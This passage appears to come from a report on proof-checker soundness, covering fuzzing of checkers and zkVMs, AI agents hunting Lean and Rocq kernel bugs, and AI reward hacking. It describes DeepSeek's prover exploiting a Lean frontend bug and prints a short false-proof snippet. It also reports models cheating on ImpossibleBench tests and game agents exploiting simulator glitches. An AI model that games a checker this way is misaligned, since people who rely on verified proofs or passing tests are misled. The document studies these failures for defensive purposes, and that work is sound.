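One unsound rule simplified comparisons between products. To decide whether y·a < x·a, the checker could compare y with x and look at the sign of a. This works for ordinary integers but can fail for integers stored in a fixed number of bits. With 8 bits, the largest signed number is 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the original comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true, but the simplified one becomes 64 < 0, which is false. The rule should have required enough bits to hold the product. Cai and colleagues used the contradiction to write a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepts for any claim.

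Another bug made the checker accept certain proof steps without checking them. These steps made up 7.2% of all proof steps for the programs in BCF's evaluation, but nobody noticed the bug, presumably because the steps in those proofs were correct. Cai and colleagues also loaded 1,588 program files, including some from real projects, into two versions of Linux, one using the checker with 13 bugs and the other using a checker proved sound. Both versions accepted the same 1,226 files and rejected the same 362.

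Cai and colleagues found the bugs through failed proofs, an AI-assisted comparison of the code with their specification, and fuzzing. The fuzzer altered existing proofs by replacing whole terms, steps and individual bytes, and favoured changes that reached new code in BCF's checker. In four half-hour campaigns, it tried about 64 million altered proofs on both checkers. The researchers examined by hand every step that BCF's checker accepted but Keel rejected.

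Fuzzing found five of the 13 bugs, including two that no other method found. One was a soundness bug in a rule that rearranges terms. The rule could safely reorder the parts of "A and B", but it also reordered sequences of bits joined end to end, where order matters. The other was a crash in the code that logs error messages. Keel never crashed or leaked memory on the altered proofs.

A similar fuzzer could test Lean's kernel by altering some of Mathlib's millions of lines of correct proofs and comparing the kernel's results with those of nanoda, another Lean checker. The fuzzer would miss any error that both checkers share, and a person or another program would have to examine each disagreement.

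### Injecting false witnesses

Zero-knowledge toolchains let someone prove that a program produced a certain output without revealing private inputs. The toolchain translates the program into a set of equations. The prover then uses a witness, a list of the values from the run, to produce a short cryptographic proof that those values satisfy the equations. If the translation leaves out an equation, someone may be able to prove a run that never happened. Testing the program on honest runs won't reveal the omission, because an honest witness satisfies the remaining equations.

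In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested four toolchains by creating false witnesses. Their tool, LIEZZ, runs a random program on two inputs that give different outputs. It combines the input from one run with the output from the other and mixes the intermediate values of the two runs. These programs are deterministic, so the combined witness must be false, and a toolchain that accepts it has a soundness bug.

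LIEZZ keeps the two runs as similar as possible and varies only one use of one input, because changing values at random would usually make the witness violate some unrelated equation.

In one case, the program multiplied a point on an elliptic curve by its input and returned 123 if the result was the point at infinity, and 42 otherwise. An input of 0 should give 123 and an input of 1 should give 42. LIEZZ combined the input 1 and the point's coordinates from the run on 1 with the infinity flag and the output 123 from the run on 0. The toolchain, Noir, accepted this combination because no equation linked the flag to the coordinates.

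LIEZZ found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness. One of them earned a $70,000 bounty. In ten repeat campaigns, each limited to one processor core and seven days, LIEZZ found the infinity bug nine times, typically after about three days. Watzinger and colleagues gave the same amount of time to a method based only on honest runs, and it exposed none of the soundness failures that the false witnesses had revealed.

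An earlier tool, *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025), took a similar approach to zkVMs. It altered individual instructions while a program was running and checked whether the resulting proof still passed. It found 11 bugs in three of the six systems tested, including three soundness bugs. RISC Zero, which was already in commercial use and had undergone security audits, accepted a proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0.

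### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build proof checkers for solvers' answers. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. For most proof formats, the agents wrote two checkers, one in Isabelle and one in Rust, and proved that each accepts only valid proofs.

Comparing these checkers with existing ones exposed soundness bugs in three established tools for checking solvers' proofs. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a formula requires statement 8 to be true and statement 10 to be false, and the file writes the second requirement as −010, drat-trim reads it as "statement 8 is false" and accepts a one-line proof that the formula is contradictory. A solver has no reason to print the extra zero, but a fuzzer or an attacker easily could.

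The agents' own system also had a serious flaw. Verus, the tool that verified the Rust code, turns each program into queries for Z3. The agents wrote a validator to confirm that each query matched the one Verus was supposed to generate, and separate checkers to confirm Z3's results. The validator's specification failed four of six independent reviews, although the validator had reported complete success every time.

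In the fourth review, the reviewer built a working end-to-end exploit using a specially written name that the validator and one of the answer checkers parsed differently. The two were effectively checking different queries, and each accepted its own, so the system certified a false result. The agents fixed the validator, then compared the two parsers on a million fuzzed inputs and a million altered ones and found no other disagreement. The reviews were independent only in a limited sense, because the reviewing agents worked in separate sessions but used the same family of models. They may well have missed errors that all those models tend to make.

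Another part of the system, which reads queries about bits and floating-point numbers, had no second version to compare it with. During a review, 18 errors were deliberately added to the code to check its tests. The agents' tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led to false certificates. One of the three swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18.

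The exploit and the missed errors were all in code that no proof covered. Philipp later tried five false proofs on the verified checker for one format, and it rejected them all. The successful attacks went through the surrounding tools, and one made a checker print "verified" after it had rejected the proof.

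## What do game-playing programs show about finding glitches?

The fuzzers in the last two sections were written to find bugs. Game-playing programs optimize only their score, and their designers usually just want them to play well, but some have found bugs anyway, without access to the game's code.

### A million points in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and tries to avoid enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play the Atari version and seven other Atari games. A network received the last few screen images and chose a joystick movement. The training method was an evolution strategy, a kind of algorithm that dates from the 1970s:

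1. Start with a network whose 1.7 million parameters are random.
2. Make 798 copies and add different random noise to each.
3. Have each copy play the game once and record its score.
4. Average the 50 best copies, giving the higher scorers more weight, and repeat from step 2 with the result.

Nothing in this procedure refers to bugs, or even to the rules of the game. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. A thousand rounds of the procedure come to almost 800,000 games.

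One of the trained networks completed the first level of Q*bert and then hopped between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, when the game should have moved on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best previous score was around 24,000 and that even Q*bert's original developers hadn't known of the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

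For their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q*bert and had each play 30 more games. The networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. A single game near a million points would have raised a network's average above 30,000, so only the first network can have used the bug. That network still scored low in 22 of its 30 games, which differed only in their starting conditions, such as a short random delay. A kernel exploit is usually more dependable because a kernel normally returns the same result each time it checks the same proof, so an attacker who succeeds once can save the proof and reuse it.

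### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so. Both teams improved, and whenever one found a new trick, the other had a reason to counter it.

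| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
| --- | --- |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |

Baker and colleagues had expected the third strategy to be the last, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But a seeker could drag a box to a locked ramp, climb on top and grab hold of the box. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seeker could ride the box to the shelter. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building.

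Anyone who had stopped the experiment after 200 million games would have seen no sign of box surfing. The agents took 34 hours to play their first 132 million games, and at that pace they would reach 380 million in only about four days.

Some hiders also ran out of the play area, using boxes as shields, and some agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics. Baker and colleagues don't say how much training preceded these exploits. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in a post about the project that agents exploit their environment in unintended ways "quite often", but gave no rate.

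### Two simulator bugs

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers who use simulated evolution. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable held by two drums, and the software controls how hard the brakes grip the drums. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator had an overflow bug that turned any force too large for its memory into zero, so programs that braked with enormous force got a perfect score for being gentle on the aircraft and pilot. Lean's reference counter, described earlier, had a similar overflow.

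In another story, Nick Cheney and others evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back up, and the robots used the energy this added to vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum size of a robot and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

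Both cases show that a search can exploit a flaw its designers don't know about, but they are weak evidence about how easily a search could do the same to a kernel. A physics simulator is an approximation, so it is bound to be wrong somewhere, whereas a kernel is supposed to follow its rules exactly. Scores also give a search more guidance than a kernel does. A robot that gains a little energy from a simulator flaw moves a little faster, and the search can build on that. A kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, with no score for coming close, so a fuzzer has to rely on a substitute, such as whether an input reaches new code.

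### How many searches found nothing?

Stories like these show that search processes can find exploits, but not that they do so reliably. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose experiments had gone as planned had nothing to send in, so the collection would look the same whether the 32 stories came from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to find out how often such surprises occur.

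The published record is also biased in the other direction. Researchers who discover that their program has exploited a bug usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result, so many exploits never appear in print.

The two larger experiments report some failures. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report finding bugs in only one of their eight games. In the main comparison, one of the three Q*bert runs found the scoring bug. If the true success rate is a third, at least one of ten runs would find the bug 98% of the time. But three runs are too few to establish that rate. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 91%, and at 0.8%, ten runs would find the bug only 8% of the time.

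The same method could also miss obvious strategies. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

Results in hide-and-seek were similarly uneven. Baker and colleagues tried seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness, and box surfing appeared only in the three that had walls. Agents that learned from smaller batches of experience didn't even learn to lock the ramps. Repeating a search may never reveal a flaw if the setup is wrong.

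### What people find when they look

People find very deep glitches as well. Speedrunners compete to finish games as fast as possible. Some play by hand, and others make "tool-assisted" runs on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator lets them advance the game one frame at a time and redo any moment that could be better. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World* lists such runs from 2011 to 2020.

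Masterjun's *Submission #4156* (2014) uses "arbitrary code execution", which means making the console run instructions chosen by the player. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) describes a related trick that skips straight to the credits. The player leaves turtle shells at specific places in a level. Then Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides, eats an enemy that he normally can't eat. This glitch sends the processor to the table where the game keeps the horizontal positions of objects, and the processor executes those numbers as if they were code. The shells' positions form an instruction to start the credits. Security researchers call an unintended computer like this a weird machine.

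Players got much faster at the trick once it was known. Hackaday (2015) reports that a player called SethBling did it by hand on an original console in just under six minutes. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) reports that three years later he reached the credits in under 55 seconds. *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019), a tool-assisted run, takes 41.68 seconds, which beat the previous record by eight frames, or about an eighth of a second. Its file shows that someone went back and tried again 23,139 times.

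Ordinary players had the same game for more than twenty years, but they wanted to enjoy it or finish it and had no reason to arrange turtle shells to the exact pixel. The speedrunners were also human, but they had a different aim, made far more attempts and shared what they learned. So the amount and aim of a search seem to matter more than whether the searcher is a person or a program. The speedrunners also had better information than the Q*bert network, because they could study the game's memory while the network saw only the screen.

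A search can turn up a glitch that nobody was looking for. *Submission #10721* (ChucJo, 2026) describes one in the space game Solar Jetman that ChucJo found "by complete accident" while trying for a fast time. If the processor is interrupted at the wrong moment during a collision, the player's pod can tow objects it was never meant to carry. ChucJo had made several earlier runs of the game and soon saw that the glitch was useful, but a casual player might have taken it for an oddity. Very old games can still contain the most serious kind of bug. In October 2026, Kaneko (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet AUTOMATON that someone had found a way to run arbitrary code in *Animal Crossing*, about 25 years after its release.

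### AI agents as game testers

Game studios now use AI agents to look for bugs, and some of the tests use a known set of bugs so that researchers can count the ones an agent misses as well as the ones it finds. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes a system called *TITAN* that detected 82% of nine bugs over five runs per task, more than human experts or earlier tools did. One of those tools tended to take the same route every time, while agents based on language models varied their behaviour and so found more of the places where the game got stuck.

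Nine bugs is a small sample, but Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, planted 48 in an unpublished role-playing game at Riot Games. One let the player destroy an item needed to finish a quest. The agents had to complete quests and report anything wrong, without seeing the code. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the planted bugs, or 65%, with up to 45 minutes for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted.

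Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, measured how the amount of searching affects the number of bugs found. They tested models on 30 small games with 124 confirmed bugs, and limited the number of actions an agent could take in each game. The agent could only play the game in one condition, and could also read its design documents and source code in the other. The best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The table converts its percentages to numbers of bugs.

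| Actions allowed per game | Bugs found by playing only | Bugs found with documents and source code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 21 | 31 |
| 100 | 29 | 43 |
| 200 | 36 | 51 |
| 500 | 44 | 60 |

The agent found roughly twice as many bugs when it took ten times as many actions. By about 300 actions, it had found most of the easy bugs it would find, but at 500 it was still finding hard ones, which showed up only when it compared events far apart in the game.

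The percentages may overstate the models' ability, because Jiang and colleagues compiled their list of bugs from an earlier AI tester's reports, which human experts then checked. A bug that no AI tester noticed would not be on the list. On the other hand, a game tester has to work out how the game should behave before it can recognize a bug, while an agent attacking a kernel only has to get a proof of False accepted.

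When the agent had access to the documents and code, it found 43 bugs in 100 actions, about as many as the 44 it found in 500 actions without that access. Lean's and Rocq's kernels are open source, so an agent looking for a soundness bug can have the same advantage.

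## Do AI systems exploit a checker when nobody asks them to?

Riot's researchers told their agents to look for bugs, so any success shows only that the agents can break a checker, not that they would do so unasked. A company training a theorem prover asks it to prove theorems, but the prover may still submit a false proof if that is the easiest way to pass the checker. People who want only correct proofs could then accept false ones.

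Breaking a checker to pass it is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task the measure is meant to assess.

### Code that passes the tests

Much of the evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests check the work as the kernel does in a proof assistant. In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an attempt to replicate the finding as a one-week course project. Also in 2025, Sakana AI's "CUDA engineer", a system for writing fast graphics-processor code, exploited the script that evaluated its programs. Code that skips part of a calculation runs faster, so a search for fast code will favour it whenever the script doesn't detect the omission.

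In most such reports, someone has to read the code and decide whether a shortcut was a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids that judgment by using coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for the largest number in a list while a test checks for the second largest. A program that follows the instructions fails, so any program that passes must have cheated, perhaps by treating the tested list as a special case.

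Frontier models often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally did so more. The tasks are the coding equivalent of asking for a proof of a false statement, so every accepted answer is an exploit. They don't measure how often a model cheats when it could do the work honestly, and the models tested were from 2025. But the trend gives no reason to expect more capable models to cheat less.

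### What DeepSeek's prover exploited

The best-documented case in theorem proving comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a large language model and a much smaller one, both trained to write Lean proofs. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. The small model surprised the researchers by solving 13 that the large one had not. It often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set into an ordinary number. The paper describes this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and gives two examples.

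Both examples were wrong. The forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) opened on 30 April, and less than 20 hours later a user named Wang Jingting pointed out that the proofs seemed to prove nothing difficult. They relied on `apply?`, as the false proof of the 1997 Putnam problem described earlier did. The next day, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines. A slightly simpler version looks like this:

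```
theorem bad : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, processed this without reporting an error or a warning. Zhu traced the cause through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that finishes the proof, so it fills the gap with a placeholder. It labels the placeholder "synthetic", which is supposed to mean that Lean has already reported an error. Lean hasn't.
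2. `Type _` introduces a universe level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention, and Lean treats this as an error.
3. The resulting error message contains the synthetic placeholder. Lean hides such messages, on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error.
4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never sends it to the kernel, and never reaches the code that would warn about the gap.

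`Cardinal.toNat` can cause the same universe error as `Type _`, so the small model's new "skill" was half of the exploit.

The fault was therefore in the frontend. The kernel never received the false proofs, and anyone who tried to use `bad` in another proof got a message that no such theorem existed. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called it a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug. The false proofs were still convincing because the editor showed no errors and the project built successfully. Even lean4checker, a tool that sends compiled theorems back through the kernel, reported no problem, presumably because there was no theorem to send.

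Using Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have exposed the trick, because Lean would have reported the theorem as unknown. DeepSeek apparently didn't run this check. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project, said that the previous version of the prover judged proofs by Lean's warning messages and that the new one should do the same. If it did, a proof that produced no warnings would have passed.

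Lean 4.13.0 had already removed this form of the bug. Zhu found a variant in the current release, and the developers fixed it within three days.

### Did the model learn the trick?

Ren and colleagues did not tell the model to look for a bug. During reinforcement learning, they gave each proof a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, 8,192 in all. Training then made the model more likely to produce whatever had scored above average on the same problem.

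This method gives extra weight to a trick that works on problems where honest attempts fail. Its standard formula weights each attempt by its reward minus the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If 16 of the 32 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1, while a lone success gets √31, or about 5.6. An exploit that is the only success on a hard problem therefore counts more than five times as much as an honest proof of a problem the model solves half the time. Another training stage added accepted proofs to the examples the model learned to imitate, so any false proof that passed would have been added too.

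Zhu at first thought the combination of `apply?` and a universe error was a coincidence. He changed his mind when he saw that the small model had used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". Xin added that he saw no `apply?` in the proofs of the previous version, even though it was subject to the same kind of check.

However, Jason Rute pointed out that the exploit could have "proved" almost any problem. A model that had fully learned it should therefore have solved nearly everything, but the small model solved only 23 of the 658 Putnam problems at its best setting. It had probably begun to learn the exploit without coming to rely on it.

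The exploit was rare on easier problems. DeepSeek released 439 proofs for miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and users found only one (0.2%) that relied on the exploit. On PutnamBench, the two printed examples alone make up 9% of the small model's 23 solutions, and if all 13 of its surprising successes were exploits, the share would be 57%. These counts are small, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which the share of exploits rises as valid proofs become rarer.

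It is less clear whether the large model cheated too. One forum user suspected it had written the false miniF2F proof. But that proof was for a validation problem, and Ren and colleagues credit 220 of their 222 validation solutions to a training process in which a small model proved the individual steps. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, rechecked the large model's 49 solutions with a stricter tool, and all passed.

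DeepSeek later revised the paper to acknowledge that the small model had exploited the bug, and removed the false miniF2F proof from its release. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 published proofs by DeepSeek's prover and another called Kimina, found no gaps. It covered 438 DeepSeek proofs, one fewer than the original release, so it seems to have examined the set after DeepSeek removed the false proof. Even so, the result is good evidence that exploits were rare on miniF2F.

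### Other provers

In March 2026, de Moura said that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat. He is in a good position to know, since those companies report Lean's bugs to his team, but he didn't say how often it happens.

Public information about other leading provers is mostly about how people checked them. According to a participant in the DeepSeek thread, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean's axiom report, which would have exposed DeepSeek's exploit. The history of exploits in Rute's thread on unsolved problems also includes Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, which announced solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. Some of the proofs trusted compiled code, the component that Trail of Bits later used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Those steps had triggered internal errors, but Morrison reviewed them by hand and concluded that they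 were fine, so the prover apparently hadn't exploited the weakness.

None of these cases involves a kernel bug. Most of the kernel exploits known from 2026 were found by people who were looking for them. For instance, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* attributes the three soundness fixes in Lean 4.34.0 to deliberate adversarial testing.

### Why the cheapest exploit comes first

Lean's kernel also had at least one soundness bug in the spring of 2025, which Mario Carneiro found that May. DeepSeek's model would have had much more trouble exploiting it. The model wrote proofs with ordinary tactics, two of which were enough to make an error message disappear, but a kernel exploit usually also needs a metaprogram.

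The table lists some ways to get a misleading proof accepted, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Route | What the prover has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the problem | Prove an easier statement, or redefine a term in the original | Redefining "+" as multiplication |
| Exploit a faulty problem | Notice that the assumptions contradict each other | A CombiBench problem, described below |
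| Exploit the frontend | Combine tactics so that Lean doesn't report a gap | DeepSeek's use of `apply?` |
| Exploit compiled code | Find a calculation that gives the wrong answer when compiled | The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Exploit the kernel | Build a declaration that should fail a check the kernel doesn't make | The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |

*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes language models that rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving the two equivalent. This takes no knowledge of Lean's internals, and a model may do it by mistake. An accepted proof brings the same reward whether or not the change was deliberate.

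Suppose one attempt in 100 changes the statement, one in 100,000 exploits the frontend and one in 10 billion exploits the kernel. If the checker lets all of these through, 99.9% of the cheats it accepts will be changed statements. If it compares each statement with the original, nearly all the remaining cheats will exploit the frontend. At 8,192 proofs a round, a frontend exploit will appear about every 12 rounds. If the checker also blocks those, only kernel exploits will remain, at about one every 1.2 million rounds.

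These rates are invented, and the last could be far too low for an agent that can read the kernel's source code. But their order explains why the lack of kernel exploits in provers' output so far is weak evidence that the kernel is sound, since a search can often pass by an easier route. Stricter checking removes most cheating, and the cheats that remain are the hardest to find. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), another forum user warned that the axiom report would have caught DeepSeek's exploit but might miss the next one.

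### Is misstatement the larger problem?

Some Lean users think the greater danger is that a correct proof will establish the wrong theorem. In Rute's thread on unsolved problems, Boris Alexeev called this the biggest problem when nobody is acting in bad faith.

The available counts support him. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audits five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, Lean could also certify a fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or contradictory assumptions. That is about 4% of the problems, but it isn't a true error rate because the variants overlap. By contrast, the same paper reports at least three proofs that used DeepSeek's exploit. In Tsoukalas's recheck, none of the 49 solutions exploited Lean, but two proved statements that were much easier than the original problems,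 which reduced DeepSeek's score to 47.

Published research has a related problem that doesn't involve a kernel bug. Xena estimates that of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about 13% of the time.

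So for AI-written proofs today, misstatement is very probably the more common problem. It is also easier to deal with in principle, because a person can check a statement without reading the proof, though this can be a lot of work. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's main library. Once people have agreed on a statement, they can require every prover to prove exactly that statement, but this does not protect against a kernel bug.

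Misstated problems also make exploits more likely. One problem in the audit concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The statement to prove is that x + u√3, where u = y − 2x, is always a power of 2 + √3. This fails for the solution x = 0, y = 1, which gives √3. The error came from the original problem, where x and u were already swapped. Because the Lean version is false, a prover trained on it could earn a reward only by exploiting the checker. Ren and colleagues tried to train on problems that an earlier version of the model could solve, but a false problem would meet that condition if the earlier version had exploited a bug to prove it.

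If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, even a correct kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence, meaning the smallest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The Lean version assumed that no number below N was a period. Lean could easily refute this, probably because the numbers below N included 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. A prover could therefore derive a contradiction from the assumptions without solving the problem. DeepSeek's revised paper gives an example of its model exploiting contradictory assumptions in a CombiBench problem, probably this one. The model could use the same strategy of looking for a contradiction on a faulty kernel.

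### A wager on a deceptive proof

In 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether an AI-written Lean proof would fool experts for at least two days. One expects it to happen and the other doesn't. The bet pays out for "yes" if all of these conditions hold:

- Within a year of the bet's announcement, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that claims a significant result.
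- The proof passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- It still takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, because it either contains a subtle misstatement or exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.

The loser will give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

The "yes" bettor, who has worked in formal methods and cybersecurity, argues that AI companies want tasks whose answers a machine can check, and that theorem proving supplies many of them. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He thinks this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported on purpose or came across some of them through reward hacking. He also expects unanticipated attacks because of his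 experience in security, where one known attack corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

The "no" bettor writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living. He agrees that AI systems will find more soundness bugs and that some will cheat, but he expects people to catch them quickly. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean gives users many ways to inspect a proof. For example, an investigator could automatically write out every definition in a suspicious proof as ordinary source code and see whether the frontend rejects any, as it rejects the one in the Collatz disproof. He worries more about an exploit buried in a huge proof, since language models can now produce 100 million lines of code.

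The cases so far support him. Lean users exposed DeepSeek's false proofs within 20 hours of starting to discuss them, and both human reviewers and Claude could tell that the Collatz disproof was a cheat. But DeepSeek's examples were short enough to print in a paper, and people are immediately suspicious of a disproof of a famous conjecture. A false lemma deep inside a 13-million-line proof of a theorem that everyone already believes would be a much harder test.

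An honest misstatement also counts as a "yes" in the bet, so that result would not necessarily mean that an AI had exploited Lean. The bet also requires someone to discover the flaw, so a false proof that fooled everyone for the whole year would count as a "no".

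## What happened when AI agents were told to look for a proof of False?

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, a computer scientist who founded the Busy Beaver Challenge, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 spend about 72 hours looking for a proof of False in several proof checkers. He gave them lists of soundness bugs that people had found and tips from experts. The checkers included nanoda and lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's separate checker for Lean.

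| Checker | Proofs of False |
| --- | --- |
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |
| Official Lean kernel | 0 |

The agents also found four lesser bugs in the official Lean kernel, none of which gave a proof of False.

Coq's developers listed 55 critical bugs in twenty years. If each of the seven Rocq proofs used a different bug, the agents found about as many in three days as people had found, on average, every two and a half years. Some of the bugs on the developers' list don't lead to a proof of False.

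Ranking the checkers by these scores would be a mistake, because the tips were uneven. An agent that knows which part of a kernel looks weak has a head start over one that has to read all of it. The lists of past bugs probably also helped more with some checkers than others. Coq's list often gives the cause of a bug and sometimes an exploit, while Lean's recorded history was much shorter. Old bugs are a good guide to new ones because related errors tend to occur near each other. For example, four entries on Coq's list go back to a single change in 2006.

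The expert help also makes it hard to say what the agents could have done alone. Much of the work in finding a soundness bug is knowing where to look, and people had done some of that work here. But the experts presumably didn't know of the bugs, or they would have reported them. The agents turned general suspicions into working proofs of False, a task that had usually taken a specialist a lot of time.

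A reader of the March results might have concluded that Lean's official kernel was sound. That conclusion lasted about four months.

An early warning came from a bug in the runtime that manages Lean's memory. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how, in April 2026, a Claude agent equipped with fuzzers tested a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. After 105 million runs, the search had exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime, an access beyond the end of a block of memory. The bug had been in every version of Lean until then. It was not a proof of False, but the official kernel depends on the same runtime.

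### Eight bugs in a month

Patrick Hulin found the first kernel bug of the summer with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released a fix on 22 July. The kernel rejected stray variables in theorems and ordinary definitions but didn't check for them in definitions whose bodies Lean keeps hidden. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported the bug. A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening."

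According to de Moura, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found six more programming errors. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, classify three of the six as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. The other two had no known effect on soundness.

Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False, which OpenAI's internal models had found. Lean's developers shipped the fixes in a patch on 21 August and included them in version 4.34.0 in September. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, on a "bug hunt" rather than a single bug.

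The table lists the eight definite soundness bugs from this period. The numbers identify the bug report or the fix on Lean's public development site. "Kernel's own process" marks exploits that don't work on an exported proof.

| Number | Found by | Error | Where a proof of False worked | External checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #14484 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No check for stray variables in hidden definitions | Kernel's own process | The exploit can't reach them |
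| #14576 | Kumar, with AI help | Missing type check in nested inductive types | Exported proofs too | Current nanoda rejects it; lean4lean had the same bug |
| #14609 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Error involving the module system | Kernel's own process | nanoda rejects it |
| #14613 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Kernel failed to recognize some propositions | Exported proofs too | nanoda rejects it |
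| #14616 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Clash with the kernel's internal names | Kernel's own process | nanoda rejects it |
| #14806 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Results of equality tests depended on their order | Exported proofs too | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| #14807 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Kernel skipped a restriction on proofs | Exported proofs too | nanoda accepted it; lean4lean probably doesn't have the bug |
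| #14838 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Reference counter overflowed | Machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda doesn't have the bug |

The table leaves out a problem in GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in unusual cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The August patch switched them to 6.3.0.

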